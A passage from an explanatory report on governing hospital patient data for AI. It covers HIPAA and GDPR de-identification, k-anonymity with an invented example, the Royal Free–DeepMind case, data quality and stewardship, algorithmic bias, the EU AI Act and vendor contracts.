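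The alternative is for a person with suitable statistical expertise to determine that the risk of identification is "very small" and to document why. HHS sets no numerical threshold and requires no particular qualification. The expert considers who will receive the data and what other information they could reasonably obtain. Some experts put an expiry date on their determination because computing power and the availability of other data change over time.

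Safe Harbor is easier to check, but it can remove details a model needs. A sepsis model has to learn the order in which a fever, a blood test and an antibiotic occurred, and the year alone does not show that. An expert can allow more detail in one field by removing it from another. HHS gives the example of a data set with ages in days but only the first two digits of the ZIP code.

Once patient data has been de-identified by either method, HIPAA does not restrict how the hospital uses or shares it, and does not require a contract with the recipient. HHS acknowledges that some risk of identification remains. A hospital that wants to prevent resale or attempts at re-identification has to write those limits into a contract.

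These routes predate current AI tools, and the latest change to HIPAA mainly concerns other matters. *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026) reports that HHS published a final rule on 19 November 2026, which takes effect on 19 January 2027 and requires compliance by 19 July. The rule cuts the time a hospital has to answer patients' requests for their own records from 30 days to 15. *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (Alder, 2026) describes its aims as better coordination of care and stronger rights for individuals. Neither aim amounts to a new route for training models. HHS has also postponed a separate overhaul of HIPAA's security requirements to July 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*.

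### Why removing names is not enough

A record without a name can still describe only one person. HHS cites an estimate that the combination of date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half of US residents. Replacing the date of birth with the year and the ZIP code with its first three digits lowers that share to about 0.04%.

To identify someone, a recipient needs a distinctive record, another source with the person's name and a way to connect the two. The other source could be a neighbour who saw the ambulance or a voter register, which HHS reports was free in North Carolina but cost more than $15,000 in Wisconsin.

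The following invented file contains six admissions in March 2026. The hospital has already removed the names.

| Record | Age | ZIP code | Admitted | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 60629 | 3 March | Kidney failure |
| 2 | 52 | 60629 | 9 March | Asthma |
| 3 | 52 | 60623 | 3 March | Broken hip |
| 4 | 57 | 60629 | 3 March | Sepsis |
| 5 | 34 | 60614 | 9 March | HIV infection |
| 6 | 38 | 60618 | 21 March | HIV infection |

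Suppose a neighbour knows that a 52-year-old woman from 60629 was admitted to this hospital on 3 March. Her age and ZIP code match records 1 and 2, her age and admission date match records 1 and 3, and her ZIP code and admission date match records 1 and 4. Only record 1 matches all three, so the neighbour learns that she has kidney failure.

K-anonymity is a standard measure of this risk. A data set is k-anonymous if every record shares its combination of potentially identifying details with at least k − 1 others. The hospital first has to decide which details a recipient could plausibly know, which here are age, ZIP code and admission date. Every combination in the file is unique, so k is 1.

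The hospital can raise k by making the details less precise:

| Records | Age | ZIP code | Admitted | Size of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 50–59 | 6062* | March 2026 | 4 |
| 5 and 6 | 30–39 | 6061* | March 2026 | 2 |

The neighbour now has four candidates. For the whole file, k is 2, the size of its smallest group. HHS sets no universal value for k, because the right level depends on who will receive the data.

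Anyone who knows that a 34-year-old from that area is in the file can still learn that person's diagnosis without knowing which record is theirs, because both people in the smaller group have HIV. A higher k makes it harder to pick out a record, but it does not ensure that the members of a group differ in the information the hospital is trying to protect.

Safe Harbor does not guarantee any particular value of k. Applied to the same file, it would reduce the ZIP codes to 606 and the dates to 2026 but leave the ages unchanged. Records 1 to 3 would then look the same, and each of the other three would still be unique. Most strangers would learn little from a unique record, since many 57-year-olds live in the area, but a neighbour who knows that a particular 57-year-old is in the file could still find that person's record. National estimates of uniqueness can therefore make a small hospital's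 data seem safer than they are.

Free-text notes are harder to protect because they have no columns to shorten or group. A letter might mention a patient's job, a daughter's wedding and a crash reported in the local paper. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital must remove recognisable identifiers wherever they occur, including in notes. In one of HHS's examples, it must delete a remark that the patient is executive vice president of the state university. In another, it may keep the words "Newark, NJ", because nobody can tell whether they refer to the patient's home, a previous clinic or the site of an accident.

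Software that searches for names and numbers will miss many clues of this kind and can delete useful information by mistake. HHS points out, for example, that "5/97" could be a date or a ratio. Transcripts from note-drafting tools make this harder because they also include small talk.

### The European and British routes

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main data protection law, and the UK has its own version. Under both, a hospital needs a lawful basis for using personal data and a further condition for using health data. A public hospital's lawful basis is often a task in the public interest. The health-data condition might be the provision of care, scientific research with legal safeguards or the patient's explicit consent. A hospital that does not ask for consent still has to show that another condition applies.

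The GDPR also treats coded data more strictly than HIPAA does. Under HIPAA, records can count as de-identified even if each has a code that lets the hospital trace the patient later, provided that the code is not derived from information about the patient and the hospital keeps the tracing method to itself. Under the GDPR, records remain personal data for a hospital that holds the key to their codes.

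The hospital must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts any use of data that is likely to pose a high risk, including large-scale use of health records. The assessment describes the planned use, tests whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to patients and the measures that would reduce them. It is most useful while the hospital can still change the design. For example, it might lead a team to use a few hundred selected cases instead of a full copy of the record system.

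In England, a duty of confidentiality from case law also applies, so a project can have a lawful basis under data protection law and still breach confidentiality. Clinicians can usually rely on implied consent to share information for a patient's own care. For other purposes they generally need explicit consent or another legal justification, such as approval under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006, which permits some sharing without consent.

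The European Health Data Space will add a separate system for secondary use. A researcher or company that wants health data will apply to a health data access body, a public authority that can grant a permit for specified purposes, including training and testing algorithms. Forbidden uses include marketing and decisions that harm individuals, according to the European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)*.

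Permit holders will work in secure environments from which they cannot download personal data. They will receive anonymised data unless their purpose requires pseudonymised records, in which codes replace direct identifiers. Any attempt to identify patients is illegal. People will be able to opt out of secondary use and change their minds, although some important public-interest uses may continue despite an opt-out.

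Most of this is not yet in operation. The regulation entered into force on 26 March 2025 and generally applies from 26 March 2027, according to Kennedys' *The European Health Data Space is in force*. The rules on secondary use start in March 2029 for most data, including electronic health records, and in March 2031 for the rest, such as genomic data. As of December 2026, hospitals in the EU still depend on the GDPR and national law. Countries outside the EU, including the UK, will be able to apply to join the cross-border system for secondary use in March 2035.

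### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In September 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust agreed to share patient records with Google and its AI company DeepMind. DeepMind was developing Streams, a phone app that checked test results for acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) and alerted a clinician. Streams did not use AI to produce its alerts, though its developers hoped to add AI later.

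In October the trust transferred identifiable records of about 1.6 million people. A live feed continued until September 2017. The data covered admissions, discharges, test orders and results, sometimes with free-text notes, and went back five years. The patients did not know about the transfer, and nobody had asked for their consent.

The trust relied on implied consent for direct care, the British term for looking after an individual patient, because clinicians would use Streams to treat people. The National Data Guardian (2016), England's official adviser on the confidentiality of health data, noted that the hospital was not yet using the app and had tested it only on a small scale. In a later letter, *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016), the Guardian rejected the trust's reasoning, arguing that developing a technology is not direct care, even if clinicians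 will eventually use it for that. Implied consent also depends on what patients would reasonably expect.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reached a similar conclusion in July 2017, finding that the trust had not complied with the Data Protection Act, partly because it had not told patients enough (ICO, *Royal Free*, 2017). The trust had carried out a privacy impact assessment, but only after DeepMind had the data. The ICO also wrote in *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case* that it was not persuaded that testing the app required 1.6 million records.

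The trust's position had some basis. A hospital cannot safely give clinicians an untested alert, and a kidney alert has to compare a new blood result with earlier ones, so once Streams was live it would need the history of patients who might arrive the next day. A law firm that audited the project for the trust concluded in 2018 that testing could count as an aspect of direct care, but the National Data Guardian again disagreed.

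A test may not need a long patient history, even if a live system does. In the later court case, Google gave evidence that safety testing had used data from 200 to 300 patients. The claimant, citing a letter from the ICO, argued that the testing had used all 1.6 million records, and the court did not settle the point. If Google's figure is right, testing needed fewer than one in 5,000 of the records transferred, which strengthens the regulator's objection.

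The project combined several purposes that needed separate decisions, because a single claim of direct care could not cover them all. DeepMind designed the app with synthetic data, which did not require patients' permission. For the safety tests, the trust could have asked a few hundred patients for permission or sought approval under section 251, which it never did. Implied consent could cover live alerts for patients under the hospital's care. DeepMind and Google obtained ethics approval for a machine learning project to predict kidney injury but did not pursue the project. The agreement also entitled them to use the data for purposes beyond direct care.

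DeepMind accepted part of the blame. Suleyman and King (2017), in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, wrote that the company had underestimated how complex the NHS and its rules on patient data were. They also said that the first contract should have been much more detailed, and that a fuller one had replaced it in 2016. They noted that the ICO had raised no concerns about the security of the data, which shows that a project can keep data secure and still lack permission to use them.

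Andrew Prismall, a former patient, later sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of everyone affected. The High Court struck out the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024. This kind of action requires every member of the group to have a viable claim. Some members might have had only one uneventful visit on record or made the same information public themselves, so the group's claim could not proceed.

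The courts did not find that the transfer was lawful. Sharp and colleagues noted that individual patients might still have succeeded, subject to time limits. The High Court judge found that some of the disputed uses were direct care, "but by no means all", and the Court of Appeal did not need to define the limits of direct care. The ruling shows that patients have little prospect of collective compensation through this type of claim, so they depend heavily on checks before data are transferred.

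### Consent, opt-out and use without consent

The argument for individual consent is that patients give information to a doctor to get treatment, and should decide whether anyone uses it for something else. The Royal Free case supports this. Digital Health's *Royal Free and Google DeepMind trial did not comply with DPA* quotes the Commissioner as saying that patients who did not know about the use of their data "could not take steps to object". Seeking consent also forces the people running a project to explain it in terms that an outsider can understand.

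The main difficulty with consent is that the people who give it may differ from those who refuse or never reply. If older patients or recent migrants respond less often, a model will have fewer of their records to learn from and may work less well for them. Consent can also be a formality, particularly when a patient signs a broad form on the way into surgery. These objections matter little for a recording made during a consultation, because the clinician can ask the patient and accept a refusal immediately.

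An opt-out appeals to governments that want data for research because it keeps more of the records and still lets people refuse. It works only if people hear about it, understand it and can use it easily. Someone who has never heard of the scheme has not agreed to it by staying silent. Exceptions weaken it further, since people who opt out may reasonably expect their refusal to cover every use of their data. A hospital that relies on an opt-out therefore has to publicise its projects, and it should be able to show how many patients know about them.

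Using patient data without individual consent is easiest to justify when a project needs nearly complete records and poses little risk. One example is checking whether a sepsis score misses patients from one neighbourhood, because the people left out of the data could be the ones the score fails. Requiring permission can also obstruct routine work. When HHS reviewed an earlier version of its privacy rule in 2002, organisations complained that needing authorisation would hinder some quality assurance, accreditation and fraud monitoring, according to the commentary that Bricker reproduces.

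A problem is that the institution that wants the data may also decide what patients would accept. The Royal Free made that judgement itself and, in the regulator's view, got it wrong. An ethics board or access body from outside the project is a better safeguard, though it can still approve uses that many patients would dislike. Public notice and a list of approved projects would at least let people see and challenge its decisions.

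These arguments support different rules for different uses. Asking the patient makes sense for recordings. For research on old records, independent approval with an opt-out seems the best compromise, provided the hospital tells people about both. Product development needs more justification than a hospital's own quality checks, because the company gains something it can sell elsewhere and the patients may never benefit.

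### How long approval takes

AI developers often complain that approval is slow, but there is little good evidence on how long it takes. *Data and data privacy impact assessments in the context of AI research* (Gilbert, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) reports on a UK workshop about the problem. Many people who develop and adopt healthcare AI regard approval by hospitals' information governance teams as a key challenge, and their complaints often focus on impact assessments. The workshop's themes included differences in procedures and in the views of those involved. The recommendations were more training and more standardised processes across NHS trusts. This is useful evidence on where people run into difficulty, but it does not measure waiting times.

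According to the Royal Free judgment, Google and DeepMind applied for ethics approval of their machine learning project in October 2015 and received it on 10 November, less than six weeks later. One case cannot show what is typical, and ethics approval is only one of the permissions a project may need. Under the European Health Data Space, access bodies will have three months to decide on a complete application, and they can extend that by another three. This limit will not include the time applicants spend preparing the application.

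Hospitals could learn more about delays by recording when a team first asks for data, when its application is complete, when the reviewers decide and when the data arrive. A six-month wait might be due to an overloaded privacy office, a request with a vague purpose or a queue for the staff who extract the data. Faster approval would help only in the first case.

The Royal Free moved the records out of the trust within about a month of the agreement, before the assessment, but this saved it little trouble. According to Royal Free London, the ICO's investigation then took a year, and the regulator did not recognise until July 2019 that the trust had completed all the actions it had promised.

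## Data quality, shared definitions and records of origin

A hospital may have permission to use its records for a model, but the records may still be unfit for that use. Clinicians wrote them to care for patients and support billing, and a field that is good enough for those purposes can cause errors in a model. To make the records fit, someone has to decide what each field means, measure how often and how late staff fill it in, and track where the data goes afterwards.

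### Stewards and the data dictionary

Hospitals that organise this work usually divide their data into domains, such as laboratory results, medicines, diagnoses and demographics, and give each domain a data steward. The steward for laboratory data might be a senior biochemist who spends a few hours a week on it. The steward says what a result means, chooses between similar fields, and responds when an analyst finds that a fifth of the values are impossible, but does not run the database. Without a steward, the analyst building the model makes these choices alone, and the next analyst may make different ones.

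The steward records the decisions in a data dictionary. A single blood test needs only a short entry, but sepsis needs a longer one because no single field contains it. An invented entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Sepsis, surveillance definition |
| Rule | Blood culture taken, at least four days of antibiotics, and a listed sign of organ failure within two days of the culture |
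| Time of onset | The earliest of those three events |
| Approved uses | Infection surveillance; training and testing the sepsis alert |
| Not to be used for | Billing |
| Steward | Lead for infection data |
| Version | 3, from 1 January 2026; version 2 required three days of antibiotics |

The version matters because the stricter rule will reduce the number of cases counted in January 2026, and an analyst who doesn't know the rule changed could credit the new alert with the drop.

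A data dictionary can keep separate definitions for different groups of staff. Billing staff follow insurers' rules and infection-control staff follow surveillance rules, both for good reasons. Giving the two definitions different names helps prevent developers from accidentally training a model on one and testing it on the other.

### Two counts of the same patients

The same encounters at Mass General Brigham gave very different case counts under three definitions of sepsis. A smaller, invented example shows how such a difference affects a model. In a hospital with 1,000 admissions, the infection team uses the rule in the dictionary entry. The coding department, which turns charts into diagnosis codes for billing, counts every patient whose discharge diagnoses include sepsis. The last column shows how many patients a model flagged.

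| Group | Infection team | Coding department | Patients | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets both definitions | Sepsis | Sepsis | 60 | 54 |
| Meets only the infection team's | Sepsis | No sepsis | 40 | 26 |
| Meets only the coding department's | No sepsis | Sepsis | 20 | 4 |
| Meets neither | No sepsis | No sepsis | 880 | 36 |

Of 1,000 patients, the infection team counts 100 with sepsis and the coding department counts 80. The departments disagree about half of the 120 patients who have sepsis by at least one definition, even though they agree on 940 of the 1,000 overall.

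These counts become training labels, the answers a model learns from. A model trained on the coding department's labels would learn from 40 patients with long courses of antibiotics and failing organs as examples of people without sepsis. Their doctors had written "pneumonia" and "kidney failure" but never "sepsis", so the model would partly learn which doctors use that word.

Suppose the hospital trains the model on the infection team's labels instead and gets the alerts in the table. Its apparent performance then depends on whose labels the testers use:

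| Measure | Infection team's labels | Coding department's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the model caught | 80 of 100 (80%) | 58 of 80 (72.5%) |
| Alerts that were correct | 80 of 120 (67%) | 58 of 120 (48%) |
| Patients classified correctly | 94.0% | 91.6% |
| Patients classified correctly by a model that never raises an alert | 90.0% | 92.0% |

The alerts are the same in both columns. Two in three are correct according to the infection team's labels, but fewer than half are correct according to the coding department's. Under the coding department's labels, a model that never raised an alert would have slightly higher overall accuracy.

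Neither count is definitive, because no single test settles whether a patient has sepsis. For an early warning, though, the infection team's definition has the practical advantage of giving a time of onset. With a discharge code, which has no time attached, evaluators cannot tell whether the alert came before the doctors knew.

### Completeness and timeliness

Completeness is the share of records that contain a value, out of those that should. Deciding which records should contain one is difficult. For example, doctors order lactate, a blood test that helps them judge how severe sepsis is, mainly when they are worried about a patient. If 300 of 1,000 admissions have a result, completeness is 30% across all admissions. If doctors suspected infection in 320 of those patients and 288 of the 320 have a result, completeness is 90% among the patients for whom the test is relevant. A later fall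 to 60% in that group would be a reason to investigate.

A missing result can also be informative. If nobody ordered a lactate test, the clinicians probably weren't worried about the patient, and a model can use that. Once the hospital starts ordering lactate for everyone, having a test no longer indicates concern, so the steward needs to hear about changes in ordering as well as in the laboratory.

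Timeliness is the delay between an event and the moment the model can use the data about it. Suppose a nurse takes a blood pressure at 14:00 and types it in at 15:10. If the stored record shows only 14:00, a model in training can use the reading for a prediction at 14:15, although a live model would not have it until 15:10. The model will do better on old records than on the ward. The remedy is to store both times and train only on data that was available at the moment of each prediction. The average delay can hide the problem if most readings arrive within ten minutes but those from night shifts take two hours.

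Missing data and late data were both common complaints in UPMC and KLAS's 2026 survey, according to Fierce Healthcare.

### Standard codes and lineage

Standard codes give the same item the same identifier in every system. LOINC covers laboratory tests, SNOMED CT covers clinical findings, and RxNorm covers medicines in the United States. A hospital's own software may list "LACT", "Lactate ART" and "POC lactate", and someone who knows the laboratory has to decide which of these match the model's intended input. Units must match too. Creatinine, a measure of kidney function, may be reported in milligrams per decilitre or micromoles per litre, and a level of 1.2 in the first unit is about 106 in the second. If a model designed for milligrams per decilitre receives the value 106, it will treat an ordinary patient as one with severe kidney failure.

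Data lineage lets staff trace these steps in both directions. If scores on one ward suddenly drop, an engineer can work back from the score to the field that changed. If the laboratory plans to rename a test, its steward can check which models use it. A useful record covers the source system and field, the time of extraction, each conversion and exclusion, and the versions of the dictionary and the model. Software can log most of this automatically, but a person has to write down the reasons. From a note such as "Excluded transfers from other hospitals because first-day data are missing", a later reader can see that the model may never have learned from some of the sickest patients.

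Many organisations have tried to postpone this work by storing raw data in a "data lake" and deciding what the data mean only when someone needs them. Gahi (2026), in *What Went Wrong with Data Lakes?*, reviewed 64 sources and almost 500 notes from fifteen years of building and rescuing such systems, mostly for banks and telecoms companies in Morocco and West Africa. Gahi concludes that the problems caused by postponed decisions compound, and calls this "governance debt". The notes do not measure these problems, and Gahi took part in many of the projects. Still, the mechanism seems plausible for hospitals, because the laboratory manager who knew why a field changed in 2019 may have retired by the time someone wants to use that field in a model.

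Healthcare leaders may overestimate their progress. Health Data Management's *Are data infrastructures ready for (AI) prime time?* reports on a survey by Cloudera, which sells data platforms, of 1,200 IT leaders in several industries. Among those in healthcare, 87% said it was very or extremely true that they could see where all their organisation's data were. The question was only about location, and a hospital could find every lactate result it holds without knowing which came from a bedside device that reads high.

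### When accurate data stand for the wrong thing

A well-known failure involved data that would have passed most of these checks. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for care management, which gives people with complex needs extra help from nurses and easier access to appointments. The algorithm used insurance claims to predict the cost of each patient's care the following year, and race was not among its inputs.

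The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. It compared how ill patients with the same score were, using their chronic conditions and measurements such as blood pressure. At the score above which the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than White patients.

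The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. The fault was using cost as a measure of illness. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so their lower costs looked like better health.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates the effect on selection by simulating a fairer programme, in which sicker Black patients below the cut-off replace the healthiest White patients above it until those at the margin are equally ill. This raises the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Both figures are percentages of the selected group, not of all Black patients.

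The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own national data on about 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers to try changing what the algorithm predicted. A target that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same scores as White patients by 84%. This was tested on existing data, so it does not show how patients would have fared under the new version.

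A data dictionary entry for the algorithm's target could have caught the error. It would state that the field holds the amount paid for care and that the algorithm uses this amount to represent the need for care. A data steward could then ask whether spending follows illness equally closely in every group, which the hospital in this study had the records to check. The entry would not have guaranteed that anyone asked, since cost is convenient and seems a sensible measure of need. The buyer could also write such an entry only if the vendor disclosed what the product predicts.

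### Recording who is in the data

A buyer or analyst also needs to know which patients a model learned from. The fullest guidance on this comes from STANDING Together, an international project on the diversity of health datasets. HTN's *Research study involving 350 experts from 58 countries offers recommendations* (2025) reports that the project drew on more than 350 experts from 58 countries. The first 18 of the project's 29 recommendations are for people who compile datasets, and cover how to document a dataset's composition and limitations. The other 11 are meant to help people who use datasets find and reduce bias.

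The project reached agreement through repeated rounds of voting, in which 194 participants from 25 countries considered 32 proposals. The recommendations therefore have broad support among specialists, but that isn't evidence that models trained on well-documented data treat patients more fairly. The recommendations are voluntary, and the project presents them as a prompt for enquiry. This is sensible, because a team could fill in every heading of a checklist without noticing which patients are missing from the data.

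For the sepsis model, a hospital could document how many admissions came from each age, sex and ethnic group, how staff recorded ethnicity, and how many patients they left it blank for. It should also list the groups of people who could not appear in the data, such as those who went to another hospital or opted out.

The document should count cases as well as patients. A training set may include thousands of people from a minority group but only 40 with sepsis. If the model detects 32 of those 40, its measured success rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%. There would be little evidence that the model works equally well for this group, however large the whole dataset is.

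### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes some of this compulsory for developers of high-risk AI. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires them to manage the data they use for training, validation and testing. Their practices must cover where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, possible biases, and gaps. The data must be relevant to the intended purpose, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and accurate as the developer can make them. They must also suit the setting where people will use the system. A recital to the Act applies the same standard to labels.

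The article also covers assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". This comes close to the step missing in the care management case, because a developer would have to examine the assumption that cost represents need, though it might still judge the assumption reasonable. Words such as "sufficiently" also leave developers much discretion. A hospital that buys a product does not become responsible for its training data, though one that develops its own high-risk system may.

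None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Medical devices belong to the second group. The Commission had proposed exempting them from most of the Act, but the Council and Parliament rejected this in May, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*.

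A developer that lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A sepsis score launched in early 2028 could therefore avoid Article 10 for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This deadline may cover products sold to many public hospitals.

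The duties could also be reduced before they take effect. Orrick notes that the Commission can now limit the Act's requirements where a product's own safety law has equivalent ones. While the amendments were still provisional, the law firm Taylor Wessing pointed out that a separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for AI in medical devices.

A hospital needs data on ethnicity to check whether a model fails one ethnic group, but European law treats that data as sensitive. One amendment, the new Article 4a, lets developers and users of AI process such sensitive data to detect bias when this is strictly necessary. They must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The article does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

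### The US rule on source attributes

The United States instead required software vendors to disclose information about their tools, but is now abandoning that approach. Since January 2025, certified EHR software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes". These include who developed and paid for the tool, which patients it is meant for, its training data, how well it performs and how the developer will maintain it. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to the National Law Review.

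ONC removed the requirement in a final rule known as HTI-5, released on 26 October 2026. The change takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Vendors must still provide the source attributes until then. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule also ends the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, including drift. ONC had proposed deleting 34 of its 60 certification criteria and deleted only 14, but it still went ahead with removing the source attribute requirement.

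ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness when it proposed the change, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the final rule, lists ONC's other reasons: clinicians rarely opened the information during care, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and anti-discrimination law. HHS expects the rule as a whole to save $1.55 billion.

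Most public comments opposed the removal. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label. Some commenters made what seems a stronger argument, that the information was meant for the hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. A committee deciding whether to buy a model has time to study its training data, unlike a doctor on a night shift. ONC's evidence about clinicians does not show whether committees found the information useful. Nonalgorithmic adds that many tools built into EHRs fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

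The attributes were limited because they came from the vendor and could not show how a tool would perform on a particular hospital's patients. But they gave every buyer the same starting point without negotiation. From 28 December, hospitals will have to ask for this information, and small ones may have little power to insist on it.

### What changes with generative AI

A large language model is usually trained on vast collections of text that a hospital cannot inspect. The vendor may not be able to say which medical sources the text includes or whom those sources leave out. The hospital can govern only the prompts, the records the software retrieves for each request, and the outputs.

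Prompts need definitions as much as training labels do. If a manager asks a model to list last week's sepsis patients without defining sepsis, the model has to apply a definition of its own, which may differ the next time. The hospital can put the sepsis entry from its data dictionary into the prompt and keep dated copies of the prompt and the entry.

An AI tool that draws on retrieved records needs a rule for which source to trust when they conflict. Suppose a tool summarises a patient's chart from the last twenty notes, and one of them repeats an old medication list that includes a blood thinner the patient stopped taking two years ago. The model could produce a fluent summary that matches the notes but is wrong about the patient's current medication. A data steward can decide that the pharmacy system takes priority over copied notes, and the software can record the lineage of each answer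 by logging which documents it used.

In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of HTI-5, ONC looks forward to tools that combine FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data, with newer standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which supplies language models with context. These tools should make it easier to send a patient's chart to a model, but they will not show which of two conflicting medication lists is correct.

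AI outputs need a label of origin because they can later become data. In the invented hospital, the coding department found 80 cases of sepsis. If a note-drafting tool starts writing "sepsis" where doctors used to write "pneumonia", that number will rise without any change in the patients, and a model trained on the codes will learn from the tool's wording. Article 10 names this kind of loop, in which outputs influence later inputs, as a place to look for bias. Staff can find that bias only if the record shows which passages a model drafted.

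### Whether modern models tolerate messy records

Some researchers and developers think much of this effort is unnecessary. They argue that cleaning records is slow and can remove useful signals, such as the fact that nobody ordered a test, and that large models cope well with irregular data. Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018) gave this view early support in *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*. They trained models on the records of 216,221 patients at two US academic medical centres without first matching each site's data to a common set of terms. The models scored 0.93 to 0.94 at ranking patients by their risk of dying in hospital, where 1 is perfect. Language models have since strengthened the case, because they can often interpret an abbreviation from the surrounding sentence.

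A model can tolerate missing cases if the records miss the same fraction for all patients. Suppose a patient's true chance of sepsis is *p*, and the records miss a fraction *m* of cases. The records will then show sepsis in such patients at a rate of *p*(1 − *m*). If *m* is 30% for everyone, a patient with a 40% risk appears to have a 28% risk, and one with a 20% risk appears to have a 14% risk. Both figures are too low, but the order is right, and a hospital can correct for the difference when it sets the alert threshold.

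Now suppose the surgical ward's records miss 60% of cases and the medical ward's miss 10%. A surgical patient with a 40% risk appears to have a 16% risk, while a medical patient with a 20% risk appears to have an 18% risk. The model will wrongly rank the medical patient as higher risk. Training it on more records with the same gaps will only make it reproduce that error more consistently. The care management algorithm had a similar fault, because spending understated illness more for Black patients than for White patients.

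The evidence from hospitals fits this distinction. Rajkomar and colleagues predicted events such as death and readmission, which hospitals can usually establish without much argument, but they did not settle how well a model trained at one site would work at another. The definition of sepsis is disputed, and the measured performance of the model at Mass General Brigham varied across three definitions. A more capable model might do better on all three, but the hospital would still have to choose which one to use. Wong and colleagues also found very different alert thresholds across four health systems, which suggests that a score does not mean the same thing everywhere.

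There is less evidence on language models. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested several on 2,400 real cases of abdominal illness and found that their diagnoses changed with the amount and order of the information. Those models are now several generations old, and current ones probably handle a disordered chart much better. But no model can recover a fact that the chart omits, or tell whether "1.2" is in milligrams or micromoles when the context gives no clue.

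Sceptics of data cleaning are mostly right about untidy notes and inconsistent abbreviations, which hospitals probably put too much effort into tidying. A hospital with few data stewards would do better to assign them to labels, units and timestamps, because a model cannot independently detect errors in those.

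## Patient data in vendor products and unapproved tools

Data stewards can look after the records a hospital holds, but many AI tools process those records on another company's computers. A supplier may add an AI feature to software the hospital already uses, the hospital may buy an AI product, or staff may adopt or build a tool themselves. The main control and the weak point are different for each route.

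| Route | Main control | How data can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| AI feature added to existing software | A contract term that requires notice and keeps the feature off until the hospital approves it | The update arrives under the old contract, so no purchase triggers a review |
| Contracted outside product | A business associate agreement, with extra terms on reuse and deletion | Staff use a version the agreement does not cover, or the terms let the vendor reuse the data |
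| Tool that staff adopt or build | Written rules, review before use and blocks on the hospital's network | Nobody reports the tool, or staff use a personal account or phone |

### AI features inside existing software

Suppose a hospital has used the same patient-messaging software for six years. An update adds a button that summarises long message threads, using a language model hosted by another company. The hospital has bought nothing new, so its AI committee has no application to review. The old contract may well cover the feature, since the vendor is still providing a messaging service, but nobody at the hospital has decided whether that other company should receive the messages.

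Health system leaders described this problem at a CHIME meeting in Los Angeles in July 2026. According to DHInsights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026), intake committees do not see the AI features that switch on inside finance, human resources and dozens of other products already under contract. Jennifer McCaney, chief innovation officer at UCLA Health, expects nearly every product a health system buys to contain a model that updates on the vendor's schedule. McCaney argued that no health system can monitor all these models, and that hospitals will have to choose suppliers partly by how well they monitor their own products for the hospital. The hospital would then rely on a company to report faults in its own product. About 50 people attended, including sponsors, so the discussion shows that executives recognise the problem but not how often it occurs.

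A hospital can ask for a contract term that requires the vendor to give notice before any new AI feature handles patient data. The notice should list the data the feature uses, where it processes that data and any new company involved. The feature should also stay off until someone at the hospital turns it on. A small hospital may be unable to get this term from a large vendor, but it can still assign someone to read the release notes and check the settings after each update.

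### What a business associate agreement covers

HIPAA requires a business associate agreement before a vendor handles protected health information for a provider. The agreement covers particular services, not everything the vendor sells. *AI Chatbots and HIPAA*, from the law firm Holland & Hart, advises providers to confirm that they have an agreement for the exact product tier and environment they use. *Is ChatGPT HIPAA Compliant*, a guide from the consultancy IntuitionLabs, lists six OpenAI products that such an agreement can cover, including ChatGPT for Healthcare. If a doctor pastes a chart into a personal ChatGPT account, an agreement between the hospital and OpenAI for another product does not cover that use.

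A note-drafting system sends recordings to its vendor, which may pass them on to another company that hosts the language model. HIPAA sets minimum terms for this arrangement but leaves much for the hospital to negotiate.

| Term | What HIPAA requires | What the hospital should settle |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | No fixed period for the vendor's copies | How long the vendor keeps the audio, transcript and draft |
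| Training | The vendor may use identifiable data only as the agreement and HIPAA allow | Whether the vendor may use consultations to improve its models |
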